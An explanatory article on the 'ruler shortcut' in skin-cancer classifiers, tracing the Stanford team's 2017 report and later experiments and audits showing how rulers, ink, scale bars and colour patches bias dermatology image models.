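# The Ruler Shortcut in Skin-Cancer Classifiers

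## The Stanford classifier and the report that it responded to rulers

In January 2017 a team at Stanford University published a computer program that told malignant from benign skin lesions in photographs about as well as board-certified dermatologists. Members of the team later reported that their algorithm was more likely to label a lesion malignant when the picture included a ruler. They attributed this to their dataset, in which images with rulers were more often images of cancer. They gave no figure for the effect in that report and did not say that the algorithm relied mainly on rulers.

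A program of this kind, called a classifier, assigns an input, here a photograph of skin, to one of several categories. The ruler has become a stock example of a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but stops working under conditions where the intended cue (the look of the lesion) still works. The correlation between rulers and tumours is spurious, meaning that it comes from how people gathered the data and not from the disease. It may weaken or disappear in a clinic where doctors take their photographs differently. That would be a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Researchers call the ruler an artifact, a term for anything in the picture other than the lesion or the skin, such as ink, a coloured patch or a dark corner.

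### The 2017 classifier

Most earlier systems for classifying skin lesions worked on standardised images, such as microscope slides or dermoscopy, which is photography through a lit magnifying instrument held on or near the skin. Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017), in *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, wanted a system that could also handle ordinary photographs, which vary in zoom, angle and lighting. They used a convolutional neural network (CNN), an image classifier that learns visual features from labelled examples. Many older programs first traced the outline of the lesion and then measured features chosen by their designers, whereas the Stanford network received only the pixels and a disease label. This was a strength of the method, but it also meant that the network could use anything else in the frame as a clue.

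The network was Google's Inception v3, already trained on about 1.28 million pictures of everyday things in 1,000 categories. The team removed its final layer and retrained the whole network on skin images, a method called transfer learning. Their dataset held 129,450 images, 3,374 of them dermoscopic, covering 2,032 diseases. The images came from 18 online repositories and Stanford's medical centre. The team set aside 1,942 images with biopsy-confirmed labels for the final tests. During training they rotated each image by a random angle and cropped it, which must have cut some rulers out of some copies, but none of the preparation steps they describe was meant to remove artifacts.

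For each photograph, the network assigned a probability to each of 757 narrow disease classes, and the probabilities of the malignant classes were added to give an overall probability of malignancy. Classifying a lesion as malignant or benign requires a threshold on this probability. The choice of threshold trades sensitivity (the share of malignant lesions called malignant) against specificity (the share of benign lesions called benign). Esteva and colleagues varied the threshold from 0 to 1 and plotted the resulting sensitivity and specificity as a curve. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that the model scores a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

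The team compared the classifier with dermatologists on three tasks. The first was distinguishing keratinocyte carcinomas, the most common skin cancers, from seborrheic keratoses, which are harmless growths. The other two were distinguishing melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from nevi, or benign moles, first in ordinary photographs and then in dermoscopic images.

| Comparison | Dermatologists | Images they saw (malignant / benign) | Full test set (malignant / benign) |
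|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma or seborrheic keratosis | 25 | 65 / 70 | 450 / 257 |
| Melanoma or nevus, ordinary photographs | 22 | 33 / 97 | 58 / 167 |
| Melanoma or nevus, dermoscopy | 21 | 71 / 40 | 88 / 922 |

For each image, the dermatologists decided whether to biopsy or treat the lesion or to reassure the patient. The network's AUC was above 0.91 in every comparison and changed by less than 0.03 between the smaller samples and the full test sets. Most dermatologists fell below the network's curve, so the network would have caught more cancers at the same specificity. Esteva and colleagues limited the comparison to diagnosis from images and called for further research in real clinics.

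The word "ruler" does not appear in their paper. The team did check which parts of an image the network was using, with saliency maps, which show the pixels that most influenced a model's output. They calculated how strongly a slight change in each pixel would alter the network's error on that image, and shaded the pixel accordingly. They published nine maps, one for each group in a separate exercise in which the network sorted images into nine broad kinds of skin disease. The dark pixels clustered on the lesions, so the team concluded that the network relied mostly on the lesion and ignored "background and healthy skin".

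That reading fits poorly with the later report about rulers but does not contradict it. The maps cover only nine of more than 129,000 images, and Esteva and colleagues do not say how they chose the nine or whether any contained a ruler. A map of a photograph without a ruler cannot show how the network would respond to one. The maps also measure the effect of very small changes to single pixels, whereas removing a ruler greatly changes many pixels at once. They are decent evidence that the network used the lesion, but weak evidence that it used nothing else.

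### Where the ruler report comes from

The report comes from Roberto Novoa, a Stanford dermatologist and co-author of the paper. Novoa had seen how well algorithms could tell dog breeds apart, wondered whether they could do the same for skin cancer, and approached the university's computer scientists. In a 2017 interview with The Daily Beast about AI in diagnosis, he warned that algorithms can pick up biases as people do, and cited the ruler as an example from the team's own study.

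Dermatologists who think a lesion might be a tumour measure it with a ruler. In the team's data, Novoa said, they tended to do this "only for lesions that were a cause for concern". A ruler in a photograph was thus a sign that a doctor had suspected cancer, and the suspicion was often right. According to The Daily Beast, the algorithm was therefore more likely to call a tumour malignant if the image had a ruler in it. It had no information about why rulers and malignancy went together, so a stray ruler could lead it to diagnose cancer.

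Novoa repeated the point the following year, in an interview for Dermatology Times' *The artificial brain as doctor*. Novoa said the algorithm was "more likely to call it cancer" when there was a ruler in the image, because images with rulers in the team's dataset were more likely to show malignant lesions. Novoa called this "just a small example" of the biases that data can introduce, and gave it as a reason people would need to supervise such systems for a long time.

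The team's statement in a scientific journal, also from 2018, appeared in *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), a letter in the *Journal of Investigative Dermatology* replying to two other letters about the promise and pitfalls of such tools. Narla, Kuprel, Sarin, Novoa and Ko signed the letter, and Kuprel, Novoa and Ko had also signed the 2017 paper. *AI and the ruler* (Alex, 2023), a post on the website Weird Universe, traced a much more dramatic version of the story to this letter and reprinted the relevant paragraph.

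The paragraph is about the lack of standards in skin photography. Narla and colleagues list camera angles, blur, lighting, pen markings and rulers among the things that vary between images, and argue that training has to account for this variation or the algorithm will base its decisions on it. As an example, they write that in their own work "the algorithm appeared more likely to interpret images with rulers as malignant". They attribute this to their dataset, in which "images with rulers were more likely to be malignant", so the algorithm "inadvertently 'learned' that rulers are malignant". The word "appeared" suggests that they noticed this in the course of their work, and the paragraph describes no experiment.

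The interviews suggest that the network that responded to rulers was the one in the *Nature* paper. The Daily Beast describes the *Nature* study, with its 129,000 images, and then places the ruler problem in that study. The Dermatology Times article is about the same research throughout. The paragraph in the letter is less definite: it uses the phrases "our work", "the algorithm" and "our dataset" without naming a model or a publication. A research group usually trains many versions of a network, so the remark could refer to an earlier or later version than the published one. The sources make it reasonable to connect the ruler report to the *Nature* project, but they do not establish that the network behind the published curves had the fault or that its results depended on it.

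Neither the interviews nor the paragraph in the letter gives the share of malignant images or of benign images that contained a ruler. They also give no figure for how much a ruler raised the probability of malignancy, or for how many diagnoses it changed. Novoa and the letter's other signatories do not explain how they noticed the pattern, and they report no test in which they removed rulers from the photographs, or added them, and ran the network again. At least one reader asked at the time whether anyone had done "a proper analysis", in a social media post that pointed to the news stories about the ruler. Altmetric, a service that tracks online mentions of research, lists the post among those about the paper.

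Outsiders cannot easily count the rulers in the training images. Esteva and colleagues state that the training and validation images were used with permission, are subject to restrictions, and are not public. The test images are available from the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) and the Dermofit library in Edinburgh, and anyone with access could count the rulers in them. But the correlation that matters is in the training images, where the network would have learned it.

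### How a ruler can mislead a classifier

An example with invented numbers shows what the team described and why it is hard to detect. Suppose a classifier learns from 1,000 images of lesions, 200 malignant and 800 benign. Rulers appear in 120 of the malignant images (60%) and 160 of the benign ones (20%).

Of the 280 images with a ruler, 43% are malignant, compared with 11% of the 720 without one. A perfect classifier unaffected by rulers would label the same percentages malignant. So an algorithm that says "malignant" more often when there is a ruler has not necessarily been influenced by it. Showing that influence would require changing the ruler while keeping the lesion the same, or at least comparing images that share a diagnosis. The Stanford team may have had such evidence for saying that their algorithm had learned about rulers, but if so, they did not include it in their public accounts.

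Now take a classifier that does use the ruler, and uses it in the way that best fits the training data. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability that a lesion is malignant divided by the probability that it is benign. A ruler is three times as common among the malignant images as among the benign ones (60% against 20%), so its presence multiplies the odds of malignancy by 3. The lack of a ruler is half as common (40% against 80%), so its absence halves them. Consider a lesion that has a 20% chance of being malignant on its appearance alone:

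- On appearance, the odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25.
- With a ruler, they become 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75 / 1.75, or 43%.
- Without a ruler, they become 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, which is a probability of 11%.

This calculation holds only if rulers and appearance are independent given the diagnosis. Among malignant lesions, rulers would have to be as common beside subtle ones as beside obvious ones, and the same would have to be true among benign lesions. Novoa's account suggests that real data don't meet this condition, since dermatologists decide whether to use a ruler partly by how the lesion looks. To that extent, the ruler duplicates information already visible in the lesion, and a classifier that is good at judging lesions by appearance gains less than a factor of 3 from it. The ruler can add information that the doctor had but the rest of the photograph lacks. Esteva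 and colleagues point out that a dermatologist's diagnosis draws on context beyond the look of a single lesion.

The shortcut does harm when the classifier is moved to a different clinic. Suppose it raises an alarm at a 30% or higher probability of malignancy, and the new clinic photographs every lesion with a ruler. The ruler there carries no information about malignancy. A lesion with a 20% chance of malignancy based on its appearance should stay below the threshold, but the classifier puts it at 43% and raises an alarm. Four out of five such lesions are benign, so most of these alarms are false. In effect, the threshold has dropped to a 12.5% chance based on appearance.

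In another clinic, nobody uses rulers. A patient there has a melanoma whose appearance alone suggests a 40% probability of cancer, well above the threshold. The odds are 0.40 / 0.60, or about 0.67. The classifier halves them because there is no ruler, which lowers the probability to 25%. It therefore doesn't flag the lesion, and the clinic misses the cancer. In this clinic, the probability based on appearance must reach about 46% before the classifier flags a lesion. People who tell the story tend to focus on the false alarm, although missing a melanoma is more dangerous for the patient.

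Nobody outside the Stanford team can say how realistic the factor of 3 is for its data, but there is a rough figure for another collection. *Interpretations are useful* (2019), a paper on training networks to disregard irrelevant cues, reports what it calls a very rough count of ISIC images, in which 13% of the cancerous images and 5% of the benign ones contained some kind of measure. Under the same assumption of independence, a measure would multiply the odds of malignancy by 2.6, close to the invented figure. Its absence would multiply them by only about 0.92, since most images of either kind have no measure in them. With those numbers, the estimate for the 20% lesion would still rise to 39% with a ruler, but the estimate for the 40% melanoma would fall only to 38% without one. False alarms are therefore the main risk where rulers are rare in the training data, and the missed cancer in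 the invented example depends on rulers being common.

Developers usually test a classifier on images that were not used in training. This would not reveal the fault if the new images came from the same sort of source as the training images. In a test set with the proportions of the invented example, 43% of the lesions whose appearance alone suggests a 20% risk, and which have a ruler beside them, are malignant. The classifier's answer is therefore correct for those images, and using the ruler improves its score. Even a rule that ignored the lesion and called every image with a ruler malignant would reach a sensitivity of 60%, a specificity of 80% and an AUC of 0.70. A developer choosing between two networks on such a test would have reason to prefer the one with the shortcut.

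The AUC can fail to reveal the problem even after the move. Where every photograph has a ruler, the classifier multiplies all the odds by the same factor of 3. This doesn't change how the lesions rank by risk, and the AUC depends only on that ranking. Sensitivity and specificity at the chosen threshold would reveal the problem.

Esteva and colleagues used file metadata and image comparison to find photographs of the same lesion or patient, and kept each such group entirely within either the training or the validation images. They also report that no lesion in the test sets appeared in the other data. These precautions stop a network from scoring well by recognising a lesion it has already seen, but not by exploiting a photographic habit common to a whole collection. The test images came from Stanford's hospital, the Dermofit library and the ISIC archive, which Esteva and colleagues also list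 among the sources of the full dataset. If rulers were associated with malignancy in both the training and test images, an AUC above 0.91 would not reveal whether the network used the shortcut. The comparison with dermatologists would not have revealed this either, because they looked at the same photographs.

The shortcut may have helped less on this test because every lesion in it had been biopsied. The benign ones had therefore worried a doctor too, and may also have been photographed with rulers. Without a count of the rulers, nobody can tell how much difference this made. To settle whether the classifier responded to rulers, a test would need photographs in which the ruler and the diagnosis are unrelated or, better, photographs of the same lesion with and without a ruler. Researchers have since made such comparisons on other networks, using ink and scale bars. *Discrimination Between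 Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* cites one in which skin markings beside benign nevi significantly reduced specificity.

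## Experiments that compare the same lesions with and without marks

In a collection of photographs, lesions pictured with rulers tend to look more worrying than the others, and the pictures may come from different clinics and cameras. Showing a classifier the same lesion with and without a mark removes these differences, so a consistent change in the score must come from the mark or from the way the researchers added it. The Stanford team published no comparison of this kind.

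### Surgical ink

Dermatologists often mark a lesion with ink before a biopsy, so ink, like a ruler, can be a sign that a doctor was worried. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested how the dye gentian violet affected a CNN approved as a medical device for the European market. The network was trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images. The team photographed 130 melanocytic lesions (growths of pigment-producing cells), 107 nevi and 23 melanomas, with and without real ink on the skin. They also made a third set of images by cropping out the ink by hand to centre the lesion.

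| Image set | Sensitivity | Specificity | Nevi called malignant (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 | 0.969 |
| Marked with ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink raised the network's melanoma scores and more than tripled the number of false alarms (calculated here from the specificities). The network caught 22 of the 23 melanomas without ink and all 23 with it, so the gain in sensitivity comes from a single melanoma. This sample is too small to show much about sensitivity, and the 95% confidence interval for the unmarked images runs from 79% to 99.2%. The fall in specificity is much more certain because the intervals do not overlap (76.0% to 89.8% without ink and 36.7% to 55.2% with it).

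The AUC fell far less than the specificity did, because ink raised the scores of many nevi above the threshold but left most of them ranked below the melanomas. Looking at the AUC alone would have made the effect of the ink seem minor. If every image had ink, a higher threshold could restore some of the lost specificity, but no single threshold would suit a clinic that marks only some lesions.

Winkler and colleagues also made saliency maps, which linked the false alarms to the blue markings. Together with the paired photographs, the maps are good evidence that the ink itself changed the diagnoses. To explain why, they suggest that ink was common in the melanoma images used for training, which "may have induced" the network to associate ink with melanoma. In *Skin Deep Unlearning*, a study of ways to make networks disregard such marks, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021) note that the model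 and its training data are proprietary. Outsiders therefore cannot check this inference by counting the marked images.

The advice from the ink study is to keep skin markings out of images meant for a CNN. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei think that changing every dermatologist's habits is unrealistic and that doing without the marks might make doctors' own work worse.

The cropped images gave the best results of all, with 3 false alarms against 17 for the unmarked images. The unmarked images had no ink to remove, so cropping must also have helped in some other way, perhaps by removing other distractions or making the lesion larger in the frame. But according to Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, an experienced dermatologist has to do the cropping to avoid losing important information, which takes time and money. Software that cuts out the lesion automatically can make errors, and it discards surrounding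 skin that a CNN may be able to use. Neither method helps when a mark lies across the lesion.

### Scale bars

The same group ran the closest direct test of the ruler claim. *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (Winkler, Sies and colleagues, 2021) examined scale bars, the ruler-like measuring marks in dermoscopic images. The study tested Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial classifier from the German company FotoFinder Systems, trained on more than 150,000 images. The team again used 107 nevi and 23 melanomas. These were probably the same lesions, since the two studies also share a trial registration.

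This time the team digitally superimposed six scale bars from different manufacturers on the images, one at a time, and kept a seventh set without a bar as a control. The seven sets contained 910 images in all. On the control set, the network had a sensitivity of 87.0%, a specificity of 87.9% and an AUC of 0.953.

Four of the six bars sharply reduced specificity, to between 43.9% and 0%. Without a bar, the network called 13 of the 107 nevi malignant. It called 60 malignant with the mildest of these four bars and all 107 with the worst. Winkler and colleagues report no such fall for the other two bars. Sensitivity stayed between 87.0% and 95.7% with every bar, and none of its changes was statistically significant. The errors therefore leaned towards malignancy, as the Stanford team had described. The study's abstract gives the number of harmful bars but not their makers.

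Two bars also reduced the AUC significantly, to 0.848 and 0.520, which a uniform rise in the odds of malignancy would not have done. An AUC of 0.520 is barely better than chance, so with that bar the network could hardly rank melanomas above nevi. The sensitivity figures are also evidence against a uniform rise, because sensitivity never exceeded 95.7%. The network must therefore have missed at least one melanoma even with the bar that made it flag every nevus.

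All six bars serve the same purpose, but only some of them harmed the network's performance. The network seems to have responded to how particular bars looked rather than to the presence of a measuring device. It would therefore be too general to say that rulers cause even this one product to classify lesions as cancer.

Digital marks have an advantage over real ones because everything outside the mark stays identical, whereas two separate photographs of a lesion can differ slightly in angle, pressure or light. However, a pasted mark may look unnatural, and a network might react to that. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei report that the group compared superimposed rulers with real ones and found no statistically significant difference, which is reassuring but does not prove that the two are equivalent.

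Winkler and colleagues recommend avoiding scale bars in images for CNN analysis unless the developers have taken specific measures against the effect. Their results make the Stanford report more believable because they show that a ruler-like mark can have a large effect of the kind Novoa described. But they tested only one commercial product on a small set of lesions, and the Stanford network was a different one, trained mostly on ordinary photographs.

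### Learned links and unfamiliar marks

A paired comparison shows that a mark changes the diagnosis, but it doesn't show how the network came to respond to the mark. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei tested whether a link between marks and melanoma in the training data, the suspected cause, could produce this effect. They took 35,574 public images from the ISIC archive, removed the benign lesions that had ink on them, and duplicated the inked malignant ones many times, randomly altering each copy. They skewed a second version of the collection in the same way for rulers. They trained CNNs on these collections and tested them on the 130 lesions from the ink study, using the original ink photographs and, for rulers, the unmarked photographs with rulers digitally added.

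The AUC fell from 0.990 to 0.902 with ink and from 0.999 to 0.831 with rulers, averaged over six training runs. The researchers had chosen the amount of skew to resemble the earlier findings, so the size of these drops is not independent evidence. But the experiment shows that a spurious correlation in the training images can be enough to lower the AUC.

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei also trained new networks on the same skewed images with "unlearning" methods. In these methods, a second classifier is trained to detect the mark from the network's internal features, while the network is trained to make that detection fail. The best of the methods raised the AUC to 0.957 on the inked images and to 0.958 on those with rulers. Reducing the network's information about the mark reversed most of the drop in performance, but not all of it.

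Shortcuts can also push a classifier towards a benign diagnosis. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, studied the coloured patches, elliptical charts for calibrating colour, that appear beside some lesions in the ISIC archive. Patches appeared in 46% of the 19,298 benign images the team retrieved and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. The team trained VGG16, a standard CNN, on 80% of the images. They then copied patches from benign images into malignant test images, excluding images where the patch overlapped the lesion.

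On the 361 malignant images that remained, the patch cut the network's sensitivity from 88.6% to 19.1%. The network missed about 250 cancers that it had caught in the same images without the patch.

The team also ran the test in reverse, erasing patches from benign images with inpainting, which uses software to fill a gap with plausible skin. Specificity on those images fell from 99.9% to 78.8%. The network still recognised most of the benign lesions without the patch, so it had learned something about lesions, but a patch beside a cancer usually led it to classify the cancer as benign.

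To check the inpainting, Nauta and colleagues also filled random areas of images that had no patches. The predicted probability of malignancy usually changed little, but in a few cases the filled area covered ruler markings and the probability dropped. The team found these cases by looking through the outliers, so they are only a hint, but we would expect them if the network treated a ruler as a sign of cancer.

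The most important result for interpreting all these experiments came when Nauta and colleagues tried to repair the network by replacing the patches in the training images with inpainted skin and training it again. Although the new network had no patches to learn from, inserting them into malignant test images still cut its sensitivity from 83.9% to 51.2%. To check whether the patches were hiding something useful, the team filled the same areas with skin instead, which caused no comparable drop. They suggest that the patches were so unlike anything in the training data that the network's answers became unreliable.

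An inserted mark can therefore change a diagnosis even if the network has learned no link between the mark and the disease. The fall was 33 percentage points in the retrained network and 70 in the original, so unfamiliarity might account for nearly half of the original effect. This estimate is rough because the two networks differ in other ways, and the effects of unfamiliarity and a learned link may not simply add up.

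Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect with dark corners, which the round lens of a dermoscope can leave at the edges of a picture. They trained one network only on images without dark corners, so it could not learn to link them to a diagnosis, and tested it on 4,124 images that had them. They trained other networks on the same images with artificial dark corners added to both melanomas and non-melanomas. These networks did better on the test images, especially in specificity. Pewton and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned to ignore dark corners instead of treating them as a sign of melanoma.

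Some of the commercial classifier's false alarms may therefore have come from scale bars that it had rarely or never seen, rather than from bars it had learned to associate with melanoma. The direction of the errors does not show which explanation is right, because the unfamiliar patches and the unfamiliar dark corners each pushed a network in a consistent direction too. Deciding between the explanations would require the training images. The distinction matters little for a patient, but it affects how to fix the classifier. Removing every mark from the training data would break a learned link between marks and melanoma, but could leave the network prone to errors on images with rulers. Adding marks to benign and malignant images alike deals with both problems.

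### Colour and ink in newer models

The classifiers so far were all CNNs trained on labelled images. Many newer systems build on CLIP, a type of model that learns from images paired with text and turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) examined WhyLesion-CLIP, a version made for skin lesions. They trained a simple classifier on its embeddings to detect melanoma, using 3,629 images of melanoma and 4,000 of other lesions from an ISIC collection.

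The team then broke the embeddings down into interpretable components. Two of the most influential components responded to a red or pink background. To test the effect of redness, the team doubled the red value of each pixel in the test images, capped at the maximum. Accuracy on melanomas (the sensitivity) fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on the other lesions (the specificity) rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The added red had pushed the classifier towards a benign diagnosis, as the coloured patches had done with VGG16.

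This is a less clean test than adding a mark, because the change affected the whole picture, including the lesion. Dreyer and colleagues note that redness in the lesion can be a valid sign of melanoma, so part of the change in the classifier's response may have been a reasonable reaction to a lesion that now looked different. Still, the classifier's heavy reliance on redness was avoidable. The team trained a second classifier on embeddings that they had shifted at random towards more or less red, and its accuracy on melanomas fell by only about 5 percentage points under the same test, compared with about 21 for the first.

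Surgical ink turned up again in a study of multimodal language models, which take text and images and answer in text. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched for the visual concepts that made these models more likely to call a lesion malignant. For the small open model OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, the list included "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (bleeding under the skin). The images that best matched these concepts mostly showed the blue or purple ink that dermatologists use to mark lesions, rather than tattoos or bleeding.

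The team placed four purple dots at random positions on pictures of skin and measured how much they changed the probability that the model gave to the word "malignant". The dots raised this probability for both light and dark skin. When the team added 16 example photographs with their correct diagnoses to the prompt, the dots still affected the probability for dark skin but no longer did for light skin.

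The pictures were AI-generated and contained no lesions, so nothing except the dots could suggest cancer. But without lesions, the experiment could not measure diagnostic accuracy or show how many real patients the ink would affect. The dots were also digital, and the test covered only one model, which was far weaker than the leading commercial systems of 2026. The team could not apply its search method to commercial models because the method needs access to their internal workings.

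But the difference between light and dark skin is new. In the CNN experiments, a network's response to a mark was fixed after training. Here it changed with the examples in the prompt, but only for one group of patients. Janizek and colleagues suggest that ink may have been distributed differently across skin types in the example photographs. If so, a doctor or developer who chooses the examples could introduce or remove a shortcut without retraining the model.

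## Audits of image collections and trained models

Researchers have examined public image collections to see how often rulers appear alongside cancer in training images, and have looked inside trained networks to see whether they use the rulers. The experiments with added marks left both questions open.

### Diagnosis with the lesion hidden

In *(De)Constructing bias on skin lesion datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) found evidence that networks can use clues outside the lesion. They trained networks on ISIC images in which a black box covered the lesion and at least 70% of the picture. The AUC fell from 0.863 to 0.711, so the networks kept more than half of their advantage over chance.

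In a follow-up study, *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020), Bissoto, Valle and Avila erased the background as well. They replaced every pixel outside the lesion with that pixel's average value across the training images, then trained and tested new networks on the altered images.

| What the network could see | AUC, original background | AUC, background replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.863 | 0.815 |
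| Lesion hidden by a box | 0.771 | 0.670 |
| Lesion and at least 70% of the image hidden | 0.711 | 0.598 |

The 0.598 is above chance even though the network could see neither the lesion nor the real skin around it. Presumably it used the size and position of the box, which depend on the lesion. Bissoto and colleagues found that networks trained on boxed images treated pictures as similar when the lesions had similar sizes and positions. Size is a legitimate clue for a dermatologist, but these images did not have a constant magnification. The surrounding skin may also hold legitimate clues. So the 0.711 does not measure the effect of artifacts alone.

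The top row of the table is more relevant to rulers. Replacing the whole background while leaving the lesion in full view lowered the network's AUC by about 0.05. That drop includes the combined effect of removing rulers, hair, dark corners and any useful information in the skin. Some rulers overlap the lesion and would have partly survived, but the drop suggests that rulers added little to this network's score.

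The clues left in the boxed images were not unique to ISIC. Networks trained on boxed ISIC images reached an AUC of 0.715 on boxed images from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. Either the two collections were photographed in some of the same ways, or the networks relied partly on a real sign of disease.

### Seven artifacts labelled by hand

Bissoto and colleagues inspected 2,594 ISIC images and 872 Atlas images by hand to find clues the networks might be using. They recorded dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and coloured patches. The correlations with malignancy were modest, and no single artifact could explain the networks' performance with the lesion hidden.

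One proposed explanation is that a network adds up many weak cues. For example, suppose each of the seven artifacts appeared in 41% of malignant images and 27% of benign ones, independently of the others. If a fifth of the images were malignant, each artifact would have a correlation of only about 0.12 with malignancy, yet counting the artifacts in each image would give an AUC of about 0.71. Real artifacts may be less common or less independent, so the example shows only that weak cues could be enough.

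Bissoto and colleagues think it more likely that the real causes are hard for people to see. Slight differences in equipment or procedure between clinics might be invisible to a person but easy for a network to exploit. The two explanations can both be true, but if the hidden differences matter most, removing every ruler from the training images would leave most of the problem in place.

The team also trained networks to detect each artifact. The ruler detector reached an AUC of 0.982, and 0.881 when a box hid 90% of the image. Networks can therefore learn to detect rulers easily. The result doesn't show that a network trained to find melanoma will also learn to detect them, because this detector was trained only to detect rulers.

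The ruler detector did much worse on the Atlas, with an AUC of 0.703, because part of what it had learned was specific to the look of the rulers in ISIC. Similarly, only some manufacturers' scale bars impaired the commercial classifier's performance in the scale-bar experiment.

### Trap sets

Artifacts can help a network classify the images in an ordinary test set, so a network repaired to ignore them may score worse than a faulty one. Bissoto and colleagues therefore built what they call trap sets. They divided the images so that the correlations between artifacts and malignancy were stronger than usual in the training images and reversed in the test images. For example, if rulers appear more often with cancer in the training images, they appear more often with benign lesions in the test images. A network that has learned to rely on the artifacts therefore performs poorly on the test.

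They then tried to prevent this with a method called Learning Not to Learn, using a separate detector for each of the seven artifacts. It works on the same principle as the "unlearning" that Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei later used.

| Network | Training | AUC, trap test | AUC, Atlas dermoscopy | AUC, Atlas ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Unchanged images | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
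| ResNet-18 | Background replaced | 0.624 | 0.705 | – |
| ResNet-18 | Learning Not to Learn | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |
| Inception-v4 | Unchanged images | 0.526 | 0.785 | 0.634 |
| Inception-v4 | Background replaced | 0.558 | 0.724 | – |
| ResNet-152 | Learning Not to Learn | 0.545 | 0.784 | 0.701 |

Without debiasing or background replacement, ResNet-18 scored below chance on the trap test, ranking benign lesions above malignant ones more often than not. The debiasing method raised its AUC from 0.447 to 0.514, still close to chance. Replacing the background worked better on the trap test but slightly lowered the score on the Atlas, perhaps because it also removed surrounding skin that helps classification. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that debiasing methods were not ready for this problem.

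They report the largest improvement on the Atlas's ordinary photographs, but that result comes from comparing ResNet-152 with debiasing to Inception-v4 without it. ResNet-18 is the only network they tested both with and without debiasing, and its gain on those photographs was 0.024, which is within the variation between runs.

The trap sets show that networks will follow artifacts when these are linked strongly enough to the diagnosis, but not how far a network trained on the ordinary ISIC images does so, because the links there are much weaker. They also reverse the links for all seven artifacts together, so they don't measure the effect of rulers alone.

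### How common rulers are

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to detect shortcuts, lists 260 images labelled "ruler" among the 25,331 in ISIC 2019, about 1%, and reports a correlation of 0.18 between that label and melanoma. The labels come from an earlier project, which had a separate label for a "piano-like ruler".

The 260 cannot be a full count of the images with rulers. For *GraphDerm*, Yousefzadeh, Esfahanian and colleagues (2025) screened the same 25,331 images and kept 19,627 without rulers, leaving 5,704, or 22.5% of the collection. Some of these may be screening errors, but errors are unlikely to explain a count 22 times as high. The 260 labels probably cover one kind of ruler, or only some of the images with that kind.

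The two counts cover very different cues. The melanoma shares below are calculated from the published correlation for the smaller set and from class totals for the larger one. Melanomas make up 18% of the whole collection.

| Ruler images in ISIC 2019 | Number | Share that are melanoma | Correlation with melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "ruler" in the ICON study | 260 | about 85% | 0.18 |
| Set aside for GraphDerm | 5,704 | 23% | 0.08 |

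If the 260 images are among the 5,704 with rulers, about 20% of the other ruler images are melanomas, compared with 16% of the images without a ruler. Apart from a small group that strongly indicates melanoma, rulers in ISIC 2019 are therefore almost useless for predicting it.

By the larger count, a ruler appears in 30% of melanomas and 21% of other lesions. Classifying an image as melanoma whenever it contains a ruler would give an AUC of 0.54. By the odds calculation used earlier for the invented clinic, a ruler would multiply the odds of melanoma by 1.4 and its absence would multiply them by 0.9. If a lesion had a 20% chance of being melanoma based on its appearance, that chance would become 26% with a ruler and 18% without one, compared with 43% and 11% in the invented example.

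The 260 labelled rulers are more informative, since about 222 of them accompany melanomas, but they are too rare to affect an overall score much. Calling only those 260 images melanoma would identify 5% of the melanomas in the collection and raise overall accuracy by 0.7 percentage points compared with calling every lesion harmless. A real network gains less because it can recognise many of these melanomas by their appearance. If it would catch four out of five of them without the ruler, the ruler could add at most about 1 percentage point of sensitivity and 0.2 points of overall accuracy.

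A cue that is rare in training can still do great harm later. A network that had fully learned the link would multiply the odds of melanoma by more than 20 whenever this kind of ruler appeared in an image. In a clinic that used such a ruler in every photograph, the network would give a lesion with a 20% chance of being melanoma a probability above 80%. The developers would have had little warning, because relying on the ruler would barely have changed their test results.

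None of these figures can substitute for the missing ones from Stanford, because ISIC 2019 consists of dermoscopic images and Stanford's were mostly ordinary photographs. Rulers may also have entered the two collections differently. The dermatologists Novoa described chose when to use a ruler, but a scale printed on a dermoscope's glass appears in every picture taken with it. The link between rulers and cancer could therefore well have been stronger in Stanford's photographs than in ISIC's images.

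### Looking for rulers inside networks

Researchers have to examine a network to learn whether it uses rulers, because even a full count describes only the images. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) examined a VGG-16 network trained on ISIC images to separate melanoma from everything else. Their method, SemanticLens, collects the image patches that most strongly activate each unit of the network. WhyLesion-CLIP, the model used in the redness experiment, then matches the patches to descriptions such as "ragged border" or "ruler".

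One of the 512 units in the network's second-to-last layer responded to measurement scale bars. The team calculated how much each unit contributed to the network's answers on test images. The response to scale bars counted slightly more towards melanoma than towards the other class, while the units for red skin and blue plasters counted strongly towards the other class. This is direct evidence that an ordinarily trained network had learned to recognise scale bars and gave them some weight, in the direction the Stanford team had described. It also suggests that rulers had a minor influence on this network compared with redness and plasters.

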